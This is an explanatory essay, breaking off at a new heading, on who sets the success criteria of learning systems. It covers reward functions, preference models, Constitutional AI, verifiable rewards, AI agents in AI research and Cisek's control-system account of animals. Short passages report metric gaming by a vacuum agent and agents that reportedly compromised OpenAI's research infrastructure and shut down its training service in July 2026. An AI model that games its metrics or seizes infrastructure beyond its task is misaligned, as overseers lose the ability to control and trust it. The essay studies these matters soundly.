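# Can Learning Systems Set Their Own Standards of Success?

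## What a success criterion is, and who can set one

A learning system is an animal, a person or a machine whose behaviour changes with experience and, by some measure, gets better. That measure is the system's *success criterion*, which is whatever determines that one output, action or state counts as better than another for that system. A river shifts its bed over the years but does not learn, because no course counts as better for the river than any other. In present-day artificial intelligence, people usually supply the success criterion.

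*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used artificial intelligence textbook, uses chess to show why a learning system needs a standard of success. A program may receive the information that it has checkmated its opponent, but it needs a standard to tell it that checkmate is good. Russell and Norvig want the standard to be fixed and to be thought of as outside the agent (anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them), because an agent that could adjust the standard might fit it to whatever it already does. They also oppose using the agent's own opinion of its performance as the measure, since the agent could then reach perfection by deluding itself, much as people decide after losing a prize that they never wanted it. In an earlier edition of the chapter, the measure is "imposed by some authority", namely outside observers. Anyone who rejects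 this orthodox view and wants a system to supply its own criterion has to answer both objections.

### Objective, reward, goal and evaluator

Researchers use several related terms, sometimes interchangeably. An *objective function* is the formula whose value training raises or lowers, such as the average error of a system's predictions. A *reward* is a number that a system receives after an action; a system that learns from rewards tries to increase their long-run sum. A *goal* is a particular state or outcome that an agent is trying to reach at a given time. An *evaluator* is the person, program or part of the system that judges whether a result meets the criterion.

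*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) has an example in which all of these appear. A robot collects empty soda cans in an office. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The objective function is the total reward the robot can expect over time. Its goal at a given moment may be to reach the charging station. The evaluator is whatever counts the cans and the rescues. Together, the two rewards define the success criterion, which is that more cans are better and one rescue cancels out three cans.

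The criterion used in training can differ from what its author wanted. *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum-cleaning agent whose designer measures success by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. The agent can score highly by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again.

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that in reinforcement learning, "goal" can mean either maximising total reward or a definite accomplishment such as grasping a spoon. The wider use rests on Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must satisfy for this to hold, without confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement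 Learning* (2024) argues that a reward function can express only goals whose outcomes an agent can always rank against each other on a common scale, which leaves out anyone who holds that two good things cannot be compared. The narrower use is more helpful for asking who decides what, because an agent may pick which spoon to grasp without having any say in what earns reward.

### Three kinds of learning

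Supervised learning starts from examples paired with the right answer, such as photographs labeled with the animal they show. The system gives an answer, and the training program compares it with the label and adjusts the system slightly to reduce the error. The aim is for the system to label new photographs correctly. Sutton and Barto describe the labels as coming from a "knowledgable external supervisor", and they consider this a limitation because in unfamiliar territory, where learning would help most, an agent has to learn from its own experience.

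Self-supervised learning takes its right answers from the data instead of from a human labeller. The training program hides part of the data and adjusts the system until it fills the gap well. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, first learn in this way to predict the next word of a text, with the actual next word as the right answer. Russell and Norvig treat prediction as something of an exception to their rule about outside standards, since it needs only the universal standard that predictions should agree with what happens.

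In reinforcement learning, the learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. After it acts, it receives a number, the reward, but nobody tells it which action was right. The reward may come long after the action that led to it, so most methods have the learner estimate a *value* for each situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. A position in the middle of a chess game, for example, can have a high value even though it brings no reward itself. The learner works out these values for itself, but they depend on the reward because they are forecasts of it.

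### Can it judge itself, and whose standard is it?

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask how much autonomy such methods give a machine. They take their idea of autonomy from the enactive school in cognitive science, which regards perceiving and thinking as things a living body does as it deals with its surroundings. On this view, a living thing has standards because it must keep itself alive, so its dealings with the world can succeed or fail, and it perceives what bears on its survival. Rafiee and Sutton then distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria of success and failure arise from the agent or are imposed from outside.

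Rafiee and Sutton conclude that people provide the standard of success in every established method, whether as labels, goal conditions, a target value or a reward function. The methods differ in how much evaluating the system does for itself. A supervised learner does none, because it can't tell whether an answer is correct until it receives a signal from elsewhere. Rafiee and Sutton put language models in the same class, as imitators of human text that depend on something external for evaluation. A symbolic planner, which searches for a sequence of steps leading to a specified end, does check whether the end conditions hold. But the check typically gives only a yes or a no, and the planner can't measure whether things are getting better or worse along the way. A feedback controller can, because it continually compares the present state with its target and corrects the difference. A reinforcement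 learner does the most evaluating, since it assesses whole stretches of behaviour by their effects, including delayed ones.

They also mention work that reduces the dependence on outside criteria, such as rewards for the agent's own progress in predicting or controlling things, and methods that build goals from the agent's experience. They consider these steps towards autonomy, but conclude that nobody has yet achieved full autonomy in the enactive sense.

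Rafiee and Sutton's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and they say that it does not make its ideas testable. They leave open, for example, whether self-maintenance in a machine would concern its battery, its hardware or its learned skills. How to classify language models is open to dispute, because developers now train such models on grades that the models give to their own answers. The planner is also hard to classify. It compares its result with the conditions, but Rafiee and Sutton do not credit it with self-evaluation because the comparison is coarse and separate from acting. Their question about self-evaluation therefore seems to cover both who does the judging and how detailed the judgment is.

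The word "external" raises a deeper difficulty. Sutton and Barto's textbook treats anything an agent cannot change at will as outside the agent, even when it happens inside the agent's body. The computation of reward is outside by this rule, in animals as in robots, because it defines the task. But then an animal's hunger is external to the animal, and no agent could have a standard of its own. Rafiee and Sutton draw the border differently, holding that a standard belongs to an agent when it grows out of the agent's own organisation, the activity by which it keeps itself in existence. Whether a reinforcement learner could ever have its own standard depends a good deal on which border one draws.

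### Four roles

Setting and applying a success criterion can be divided into four tasks. Someone or something has to *set the standard*, which means fixing what counts as better, *choose the particular goal* to aim at now, and *judge the result*. Someone may also *revise the standard* when it turns out to be a bad one. Rafiee and Sutton's two questions deal with judging and setting. Choosing and revising should be treated separately because different parties can do them.

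Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, show how far a system can go in choosing intermediate goals without setting its own criterion of success. Imagine a robot whose designer wants it to become unbeatable at chess. It may decide to recharge its battery, then to practise handling the pieces, and only then to play. They write that some present-day robots do choose intermediate goals of this kind. But such a robot cannot announce that it would rather not play today and will watch the others instead. Andler and Khamassi distinguish original autonomy from derived autonomy. Their example of derived autonomy is an "autonomous" submarine that plots its own course to a wreck because an operator has sent it there to fetch something.

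Revision of a success criterion mostly happens where the learner cannot observe it. According to Sutton and Barto, designing a reward is often informal trial and error. If the agent learns the wrong thing, or learns too slowly, the designer changes the reward and starts again. While doing so, the designer judges the agent by a second, unwritten standard that the reward formula does not yet capture. Russell and Norvig's worry about self-delusion applies mainly to the role of revising the standard. A system that judges its own results against a standard it cannot change may judge them badly, but it cannot succeed by making the standard easier to meet.

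### Three senses of "external supervisor"

The claim that a system learns without an external supervisor can mean at least three things. In the narrowest sense, a supervisor is someone who labels examples or assigns scores during learning. A reinforcement learner whose reward comes from a few lines of code has no supervisor in this sense.

When engineers call a method unsupervised, they usually mean only that it has no labeller. It still has a designer, who wrote the code beforehand and may never look at a training run. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, sequential decision making relies on the user to define the reward function.

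In the widest sense, any selection process that shaped a learner can set its success criterion. Sutton and Barto note that the parts of our brains that generate reward signals evolved over millions of years, as our ancestors struggled to pass on their genes. Russell and Norvig count pain and hunger as hard-wired standards. Researchers have reproduced this kind of selection in software. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used a measure of reproductive fitness to choose a learner's reward function, and the experimenters did the selecting centrally. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) removes the central scorer. Each simulated agent inherits a slightly mutated copy of its parent's reward function, learns from it, and dies of hunger or old age. Reward functions that help agents survive and reproduce spread without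 anyone ranking the agents, although people still wrote the rules of the simulated world, including death from hunger.

There are reasons both for and against counting natural selection as a supervisor. Selection explains why a learner has one criterion rather than another, and it was operating before the learner existed. But selection has no goals, and once the criterion is in place, the animal can use it without further input from selection. Both answers raise problems. If selection counts, no animal sets its own standards, so a machine's failure to do so does not distinguish it from animals. If selection does not count, an engineer could remove the supervisor by letting a simulated evolution write the reward function, which seems too easy.

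### A thermostat, a chess program and a bacterium

Three simple systems show how different parties can fill the roles. One is a chess program that trains by self-play, playing against copies of itself.

| Role | Thermostat | Self-play chess program | Bacterium swimming towards sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The manufacturer: closer to the dial's temperature is better | The programmers: a win is better than a draw, a draw than a loss | Selection, or the cell's own need to stay alive |
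| Choosing the particular goal | The householder, who turns the dial | Nobody: the aim is always to win, and the program picks only moves | Nobody: the cell follows what its receptors detect |
| Judging the result | The thermostat | Code that applies the rules at the end of a game, and the program's own value estimates before that | The cell's receptors and signalling proteins |
| Revising the standard | The manufacturer, in a new model | The programmers | Selection, over generations |

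A thermostat constantly checks the room's temperature against a target but never learns, so self-evaluation does not prove learning. A householder who turns the dial changes only the *set point*, the value at which a control system is meant to hold a variable. The manufacturer decided that success means staying close to the set point.

The chess program's practice games are scored automatically, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. From these scores the program can learn to recognise good positions, and what it learns may exceed anything its programmers know about chess. But the programmers could still swap the scores for a win and a loss. The program has no mechanism to prevent this, and the same learning procedure would then work towards making it expert at losing.

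The bacterium swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration around it is rising, so it drifts towards the source. It has no labeller and no designer, so it is harder to say who set its standard. One answer is that selection did, because ancestors that swam towards food left more descendants. The bacterium is then like the chess program, with selection in place of the programmers. Another answer is that sugar is good for this cell because the cell has to burn it to go on existing. In that case the standard is the cell's own in a way that the value of a win never was for the chess program.

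Engineers already let learning machines do much of the judging and some of the choosing. Could a machine also set the standard by which it learns? If it did, would that remove the need for only a scorer, or also for a designer and a history of selection?

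## Who sets the criteria of current AI systems

Developers usually train a chatbot's underlying language model in several stages, each with its own success criterion. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then to increase a reward. That reward may come from people's comparisons of answers, from a model applying written principles, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to "What is 17 × 24?" is 408. Developers vary the order and mix the rewards, but people make choices at every stage.

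### Predicting the next word

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up the token that actually comes next and computes the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the tokens before it. Suppose a web page contains the line "17 × 24 = 408", and 408 is a single token. If the model assigns 408 a probability of 0.2, the loss at that position is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.22.

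The criterion for a language model in training is agreement with the text, even where the text is wrong. Suppose ten pages contain "17 × 24 =", and nine continue with 408 while one mistakenly continues with 398. A model that gives 408 a probability of 0.9 and 398 a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 on these lines. A model that gives 408 a probability of 0.99 and 398 a probability of 0.01 favors the right answer more strongly but does worse, with an average loss of 0.47.

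People chose both this loss and the training text. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Radford and colleagues collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only those whose links had earned at least three points from other users. They took this as a sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. Thousands of Reddit users thus unknowingly helped decide what the model would learn to predict.

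### Does next-token prediction have a supervisor?

Radford and colleagues titled their paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. "Unsupervised" is fair in the narrow sense that nobody labeled the training examples. Nobody had to mark 408 as the correct continuation of "17 × 24 =", because the next token was already in the text.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, question how much the lack of labels separates GPT-2 from a system trained with them. They compare it with FaceNet, a face-recognition network that learned from 200 million photographs labelled with 8 million identities. FaceNet's training program needs these labels because it makes the network's internal descriptions of two photographs more similar if they show the same person and less similar if they show different people. GPT-2 learned from 8 million documents without such labels.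 But Hasson and colleagues hold that human behaviour ultimately governs both objective functions, because people's use of language gives the text its structure. They also point out that every learner can predict from context at every stage of development, since the next word arrives whether or not a teacher is present.

Both points seem right, and they concern different parts of the criterion. Next-token prediction has no labeller, because the many people who wrote the text supplied the right answers without grading anything, most of them before the model existed. The designers turned that text into a standard by deciding that a better model is one that gives the actual next token a higher probability. They would still be setting the standard if they replaced the text with thermometer readings, which have no human author.

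### Rewards from human comparisons

A model that has only learned to predict text may continue "What is 17 × 24?" with "What is 18 × 24?", because worksheets often list similar questions in a row. Developers therefore train it further on questions paired with good answers written by people or other models. The loss is the same as before, but somebody has now picked the texts because they show how an assistant should behave.

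It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so developers also ask people to compare answers. Suppose answer A is "408, because 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68", and answer B is just "408". A contractor reads both and prefers A. From many such comparisons the developers fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score r. They usually assume a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

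P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the contractor's choice, which is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. The scores therefore predict which answer people would choose, but don't measure whether either answer is good enough.

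The language model then tries to produce answers that score highly. The reward model has seen only certain kinds of answers, though, and its scores may be unreliable for others. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before this stage. An answer y earns

r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer scores 2, its probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.40, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 8, or 0.21, and the answer earns 1.79.

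The choice of β strongly affects how often the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer. Under this objective, the best achievable model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Suppose the original model was equally likely to give the explained answer and the bare one, and their scores differ by 1, as above. With β set to 1, the trained model would give the explained answer 73% of the time, the same as the share of people expected to prefer it. With β set to 0.1, it would do so 99.995% of the time. The developers, not the contractors who made the comparisons, therefore decide whether a preference that roughly three in four people share becomes a tendency of the model or nearly a rule.

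Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this procedure in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), with about 40 contractors who were given written labelling instructions. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and had learned only to predict text. So changing the criterion improved the answers, as the contractors judged them, more than making the model a hundred times larger did. But the contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so they supplied an average of somewhat different standards, which the researchers had tried to make more consistent through the instructions.

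### Feedback from written principles

Having people compare answers is slow and expensive, but a model can make the comparisons instead. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a language model a question, two answers and a written principle, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They trained a preference model to match the probabilities the language model gave the two options, then used the preference model's scores as the reward. The principles covered harmlessness, and people still made the comparisons for helpfulness.

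The arithmetic question can go through the same procedure. Suppose the principle favours answers that let the reader check the working, and the judging model gives the explained answer a probability q of 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores that fit this best differ by

r(A) − r(B) = ln( q / (1 − q) ) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

If the principle favours brevity instead, and the judging model gives the explained answer only 0.3, the difference is −0.85 and training pushes the other way. In both cases, the person who chose the principle determined which answer training favours, even though no person compared the two answers.

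The judging model also influences the criteria. A phrase such as "helpful to the reader" does not specify how many lines of working are too many, so the model must interpret it. That interpretation comes from human text and earlier training, so it is not independent of people, but whoever wrote the principle may not have anticipated it. The judge may even be a copy of the model in training, in which case the model in effect rewards itself.

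Anthropic still works from written principles. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which mostly explains the values it wants the model to have. Anthropic said that Claude models use the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, and that it had asked Claude models for comments on the text. A model can therefore advise on the standard for later models, but Anthropic decides which comments to accept.

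### Answers that a program can check

Arithmetic questions allow a simpler method. The developers store the correct answer, 408, with the question, and a short program gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches it and 0 if it does not. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it prominent with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports that a model called R1-Zero learned to reason from such rewards without examples of reasoning to imitate during that stage of training.

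DeepSeek's method, *group relative policy optimisation*, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the average of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Aᵢ is the *advantage* of answer i. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Suppose the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. The numbers change as the model improves:

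| Right answers out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | (none) |

Only 408 earns a reward, however the other answers in the group score, so the model does not set its own standard of success. Comparing the answers changes only how much the model learns from each one.

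When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need questions that the model gets right some of the time. For the Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, people set the rule that questions should be as hard as possible while still being learnable, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes choosing 3,995 that met it. In 170 training steps on these questions, the largest model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

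The checker also tests only what its designers specified. If the model writes that 17 × 20 is 350 and 17 × 4 is 58, the two mistakes cancel, the total is still the correct 408, and the reward is 1. DeepSeek met a milder problem of this kind when R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to read but did not affect the reward. The model had learned on its own that long reasoning and checking its work led to more right answers, but the researchers decided that readability mattered too. In the next version they added a reward for keeping to one language, even though they found in tests that it slightly lowered performance.

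Few questions have an answer as definite as a number, so recent systems combine several kinds of reward. The Qwen3 report describes more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Depending on the task, the score came from fixed rules, a model that compared the answer with a reference answer, or a reward model trained on human preferences. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes a model that judges answers to general questions, using a separate list of criteria for each question.

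Some evidence suggests that what models become good at depends partly on whether their answers can be checked. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which AI companies had deliberately targeted and where a program can easily verify an answer. The fourth measure, from a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions, but warns that the series was too short to rule out a change. If this explanation is right, the abilities of these models depend partly on what people choose to score and partly on what they can score easily.

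### Sutton's claim that language models lack goals

In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, whose textbook and reward hypothesis appeared in the previous section, denied that next-token prediction gives a language model "a substantive goal". He regards the ability to achieve goals as the essence of intelligence, and he thinks a goal has to concern the world outside the system. A predictor does not influence the tokens that come next. If the training text contains "17 × 24 = 408", the model can assign the 408 a higher or lower probability but cannot change it.

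Rafiee and Sutton use a related example from Goddu and colleagues. A system that has watched many traffic lights may predict green, yellow and red very accurately. When the light breaks down, or someone needs to stop the traffic, the system has no way to respond, because it has learned the sequence but not how to change it.

After training a model on prediction, developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks, where the model's output affects both its later steps and whether it receives a reward. A model that writes out its working is more likely to reach the correct answer and be rewarded, but a poor choice in the first line can spoil the result twenty lines later. When Patel brought up models that solve mathematical problems, Sutton allowed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, since its developers in some way give it that goal. But he considered mathematics a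 special case, because working out the consequences of assumptions is a matter of computation, whereas an agent has to learn from experience how the physical world responds to its actions.

The reply rebuts the claim that a language model can have no goal because it only predicts. A model that acts, receives a reward and changes its behaviour to get more is pursuing a goal by Sutton's own account of reinforcement learning, at least during training. The reply is weaker against his wider complaint that these models mostly stop learning when people start to use them. The finished chatbot receives no reward for answering a customer's arithmetic question, and is usually no better at the next one. Whether it then has a goal, or only habits produced by earlier rewards, depends on what training has left inside the network, which may include goals nobody specified.

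The two sides disagree much less about who set the criterion. DeepSeek's researchers gave R1-Zero its reward, and Rafiee and Sutton hold that reward functions in reinforcement learning are external. Reinforcement learning may answer the objection that language models have no goals, but people supply those goals.

### Agents with an assignment

An *AI agent*, as the term is now used commercially, is a model that can run programs, edit files or search the web over many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Suppose a teacher finds that a quiz program marks a correct answer, 408, as wrong and asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent might reproduce the error, find 398 in the answer key, trace it to a faulty multiplication routine, correct the routine and test other questions. The teacher listed none of these subgoals and may not understand them, but their purpose comes from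 the teacher's request. Deleting the question would also stop 408 from being marked wrong, but it would be a failure because the teacher wanted a quiz that works.

Tests of research ability also use criteria that the model did not set. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and replicate the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. A model may need considerable ingenuity to get old code running, but it succeeds only if its results match the published ones.

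Research on AI itself is a harder case, where agents now do much of the work and choosing the right question is a large part of the job. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. But the company says that "people still set our research priorities", and that they also judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

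OpenAI gives two kinds of evidence for this division of labour. It sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the tokens. It also looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of the ones agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

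Neither figure shows who directs the research. An agent could choose a project's direction in one sentence and then write code for the rest of the week, so its planning would barely affect the token count. An intervention might correct an agent's aim or merely supply a missing password. OpenAI also used an AI agent to classify which tasks had succeeded. The evidence that people set the priorities is therefore mainly the company's description of how it works. An incident in July 2026 provides some further support. OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, shut down the service it used for training, and later restored it with more restrictions. The agents had evidently pursued subgoals the company did not want, but the company could still stop the training.

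The same month, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. The term comes from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so well over half was at the "collaborates" level.

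Someone who "leads" a research project in the everyday sense normally helps decide what it is for, whereas an agent at AL4 starts from a prompt that somebody else has written. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system could identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Anthropic said that Claude had not reached that level in any area it measured.

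The 26% is also Anthropic's own estimate, based on an index it built from internal work records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that independent evaluators inside the company will monitor such figures.

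An outside assessment followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found people remained in control and that much of the speed-up came from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised one of METR's conclusions as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The assessment agrees with Anthropic's account, but outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,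 as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

An agent that reached AL5 would make more of the choices, but it would not necessarily set the standard of success. A slow training run or a low test score is a problem only to someone who wants faster runs or higher scores, and an agent could spend years finding and solving such problems for its company. Agents may gain influence over the criteria less conspicuously, by writing the programs that apply them. OpenAI lists writing evaluations among the steps of AI research, and its researchers now delegate much of their coding to agents. If a researcher asks an agent for a program to check arithmetic answers, the agent may have to decide whether to reward "408.0" or "four hundred and eight" when the correct answer is 408. The researcher can overrule that decision, but only if someone reads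 the code.

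## Paul Cisek's argument from living control systems

Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montréal, holds that the brain is a control system whose function is to keep the animal in a good state by acting on the world. He developed this idea to explain behaviour and the layout of the brain, but he also uses it to contrast animals with machines. An animal that is fed, warm and safe is doing well whether or not anyone has decided that it should be, while an image-recognition program is doing well only if its answers match the ones its programmers wanted.

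### Hunger as a control loop

A feedback controller needs a variable, a desirable range for it, a way to detect when the variable leaves that range, and an action that tends to bring it back. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) uses food as its example and starts with the earliest forms of life.

According to the theories Cisek draws on, life began about 3.6 billion years ago as sets of chemical reactions that kept remaking their own ingredients and copied themselves. Cells later kept their internal chemistry and membranes in the condition these reactions needed. Biologists call this internal control physiology. But a cell cannot make every chemical it needs, so it has to absorb some from the water around it. If it is in a poor spot, moving at random is likely to take it somewhere richer, because nutrients are unevenly spread. Part of the control loop then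 runs through the outside world, and Cisek calls this kind of control behaviour. On this account, when a person's liver releases stored sugar, it controls much the same thing as the person does by walking to the fridge, but by a shorter route.

Let n be an animal's nutrient level and L the lowest level in its desirable range. The shortfall is

d = max(0, L − n)

Cisek calls the condition that motivates an action its *impetus*. Here the impetus is the shortfall, or hunger, and the animal keeps acting until d is back to zero. Engineers call this *negative feedback*, because the action removes the condition that set it off.

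Cisek works through the loop for some of the earliest animals with nerve cells, which lived more than 750 million years ago and had the shape of an upside-down cup. Cells at the top sensed nutrients in the water and released hormones when there were plenty. A ring of cells around the opening at the bottom contracted in one of two patterns. One pattern drew in water, from which the animal filtered food, and the other pushed water out and drove the animal along. A hungry animal fed if there was food around it and swam off if there was none. Suppose that its desirable range starts at 60 units, that swimming costs it 1 unit a minute, and that feeding gains it 4 units a minute:

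| Minute | Nutrient level | Shortfall | Food nearby? | What the animal does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | No | Swims for 4 minutes |
| 4 | 46 | 14 | Yes | Feeds for 2 minutes, until the food runs out |
| 6 | 54 | 6 | No | Swims for 2 minutes |
| 8 | 52 | 8 | Yes | Feeds for 2 minutes |
| 10 | 60 | 0 | Yes | Stops |

Swimming increases the shortfall from 10 to 14 in the first four minutes, but it is still the right thing to do because it later leads to food. Feeding uses up the local food, which sends the animal off to search again, and raises the nutrient level, which eventually stops the search. The animal does all this without receiving a score from outside.

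Cisek admits that the scenario is hypothetical, but he cites evidence from living animals for much of it. In nematodes, flatworms, molluscs and vertebrates, which are only distantly related, the switch between feeding on the spot and searching further away depends on the chemical dopamine. Many organisms, from microorganisms to human hunter-gatherers, search locally in short bouts separated by long moves. In vertebrates, the cells at the top of the cup became the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that still does much of the high-level control of hunger.

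The impetus can also lie outside the animal. In amphioxus, a small fish-like creature that lives in sand, a shadow on a patch of light-sensitive cells triggers fast swimming that continues until the shadow is gone. The animal needs no internal picture of a predator. Cisek stresses that an impetus need not involve explicitly comparing the present state with a stored target; a goal of this kind exists only in how the loop works.

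More broadly, Cisek proposes that the nervous system evolved by extending such control further into the world. A sense of smell let animals judge food before swallowing it, and eyes let them approach or avoid things at a distance. As these control loops multiplied, animals needed a way to choose between them. In the lamprey, a jawless fish, a small object in view excites cells that produce approach, while a large, looming one excites cells with a higher threshold that produce escape. A lamprey facing two predators can swim midway between the two escape routes, but a midway course between two pieces of food would miss both, so one response has to suppress the other. In such an animal, competition among circuits determines the particular goal, without a higher-level system to make the choice.

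### What Cisek says about machines

In *Beyond the computer metaphor* (1999), Cisek objected to describing behaviour as the computation of a response to a stimulus, because this covers how sensation leads to action but leaves out how the action affects the next sensation. He has kept to this view since. The host's notes to two Brain Inspired podcast interviews, *Forward Through Evolution* (2020) and its sequel *Backward Through The Brain* (2020), describe him as tracing all behaviour and thought to feedback control. Queen's University's *Brain Evolution and the Continuous Extension of Control* (2026) announced a lecture by him on the same theme for March 2026.

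He applies the view to machines in "The brain is a control system", his chapter in a collection by Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues (2022), *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind*. A car processes energy, he writes, but nobody could explain windscreen wipers from that fact alone, because a car is for moving people from place to place. Likewise, the brain processes information, but only as a means of controlling behaviour. A car gets its purpose from the people who make and drive it, so the comparison doesn't explain where the brain's purpose comes from.

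Cisek answers by distinguishing two kinds of system. Some take an input and have to produce the proper output, and what counts as proper is usually "up to the designer of the system". In machine vision, his example, the proper output is the correct label for each object, according to rules implicit in the training examples. The purpose is therefore external to the system, "imposed by the goals of the programmer". A control system has the opposite task of producing whatever output leads to the proper *input*. Cisek thinks it is trivial to say what the proper input is for an animal. Signals of being fed, warm and safe are desirable because they go with continued functioning, and signals of a nearby predator are undesirable.

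Cisek writes nothing more in the chapter about who defines success for a machine. He does not discuss reinforcement learning there, and applying his point to reward functions or chatbots extends it. He also does not say there that machines could never have their own standards. He counts engineers such as Norbert Wiener and the roboticist Rodney Brooks among those who saw the brain as a control system, and he expects the idea to help engineering as well as science.

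He does not claim that animals choose their standards either. In the 2019 article, evolution establishes the control loops, and it can do so because the laws of chemistry and the distribution of nutrients are reliable. The slogan that living things set their own goals and machines do not is therefore stronger than these texts on both sides. A version closer to them runs as follows:

1. A system that only turns inputs into outputs has no standard of its own, so a designer has to decide which outputs are right.
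2. Present-day AI systems only turn inputs into outputs.
3. An animal's brain is a control system, which acts to bring its inputs into a desirable range.
4. The desirable range consists of the states in which the animal goes on functioning, so no designer has to specify it.
5. An animal's standard of success therefore comes from its own way of staying alive, and an AI system's comes from people.

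Cisek makes the claim in premise 2 about multilayer networks that learn from example pairs. The conclusion generalises his contrast between one such network and an animal.

### Do the premises hold?

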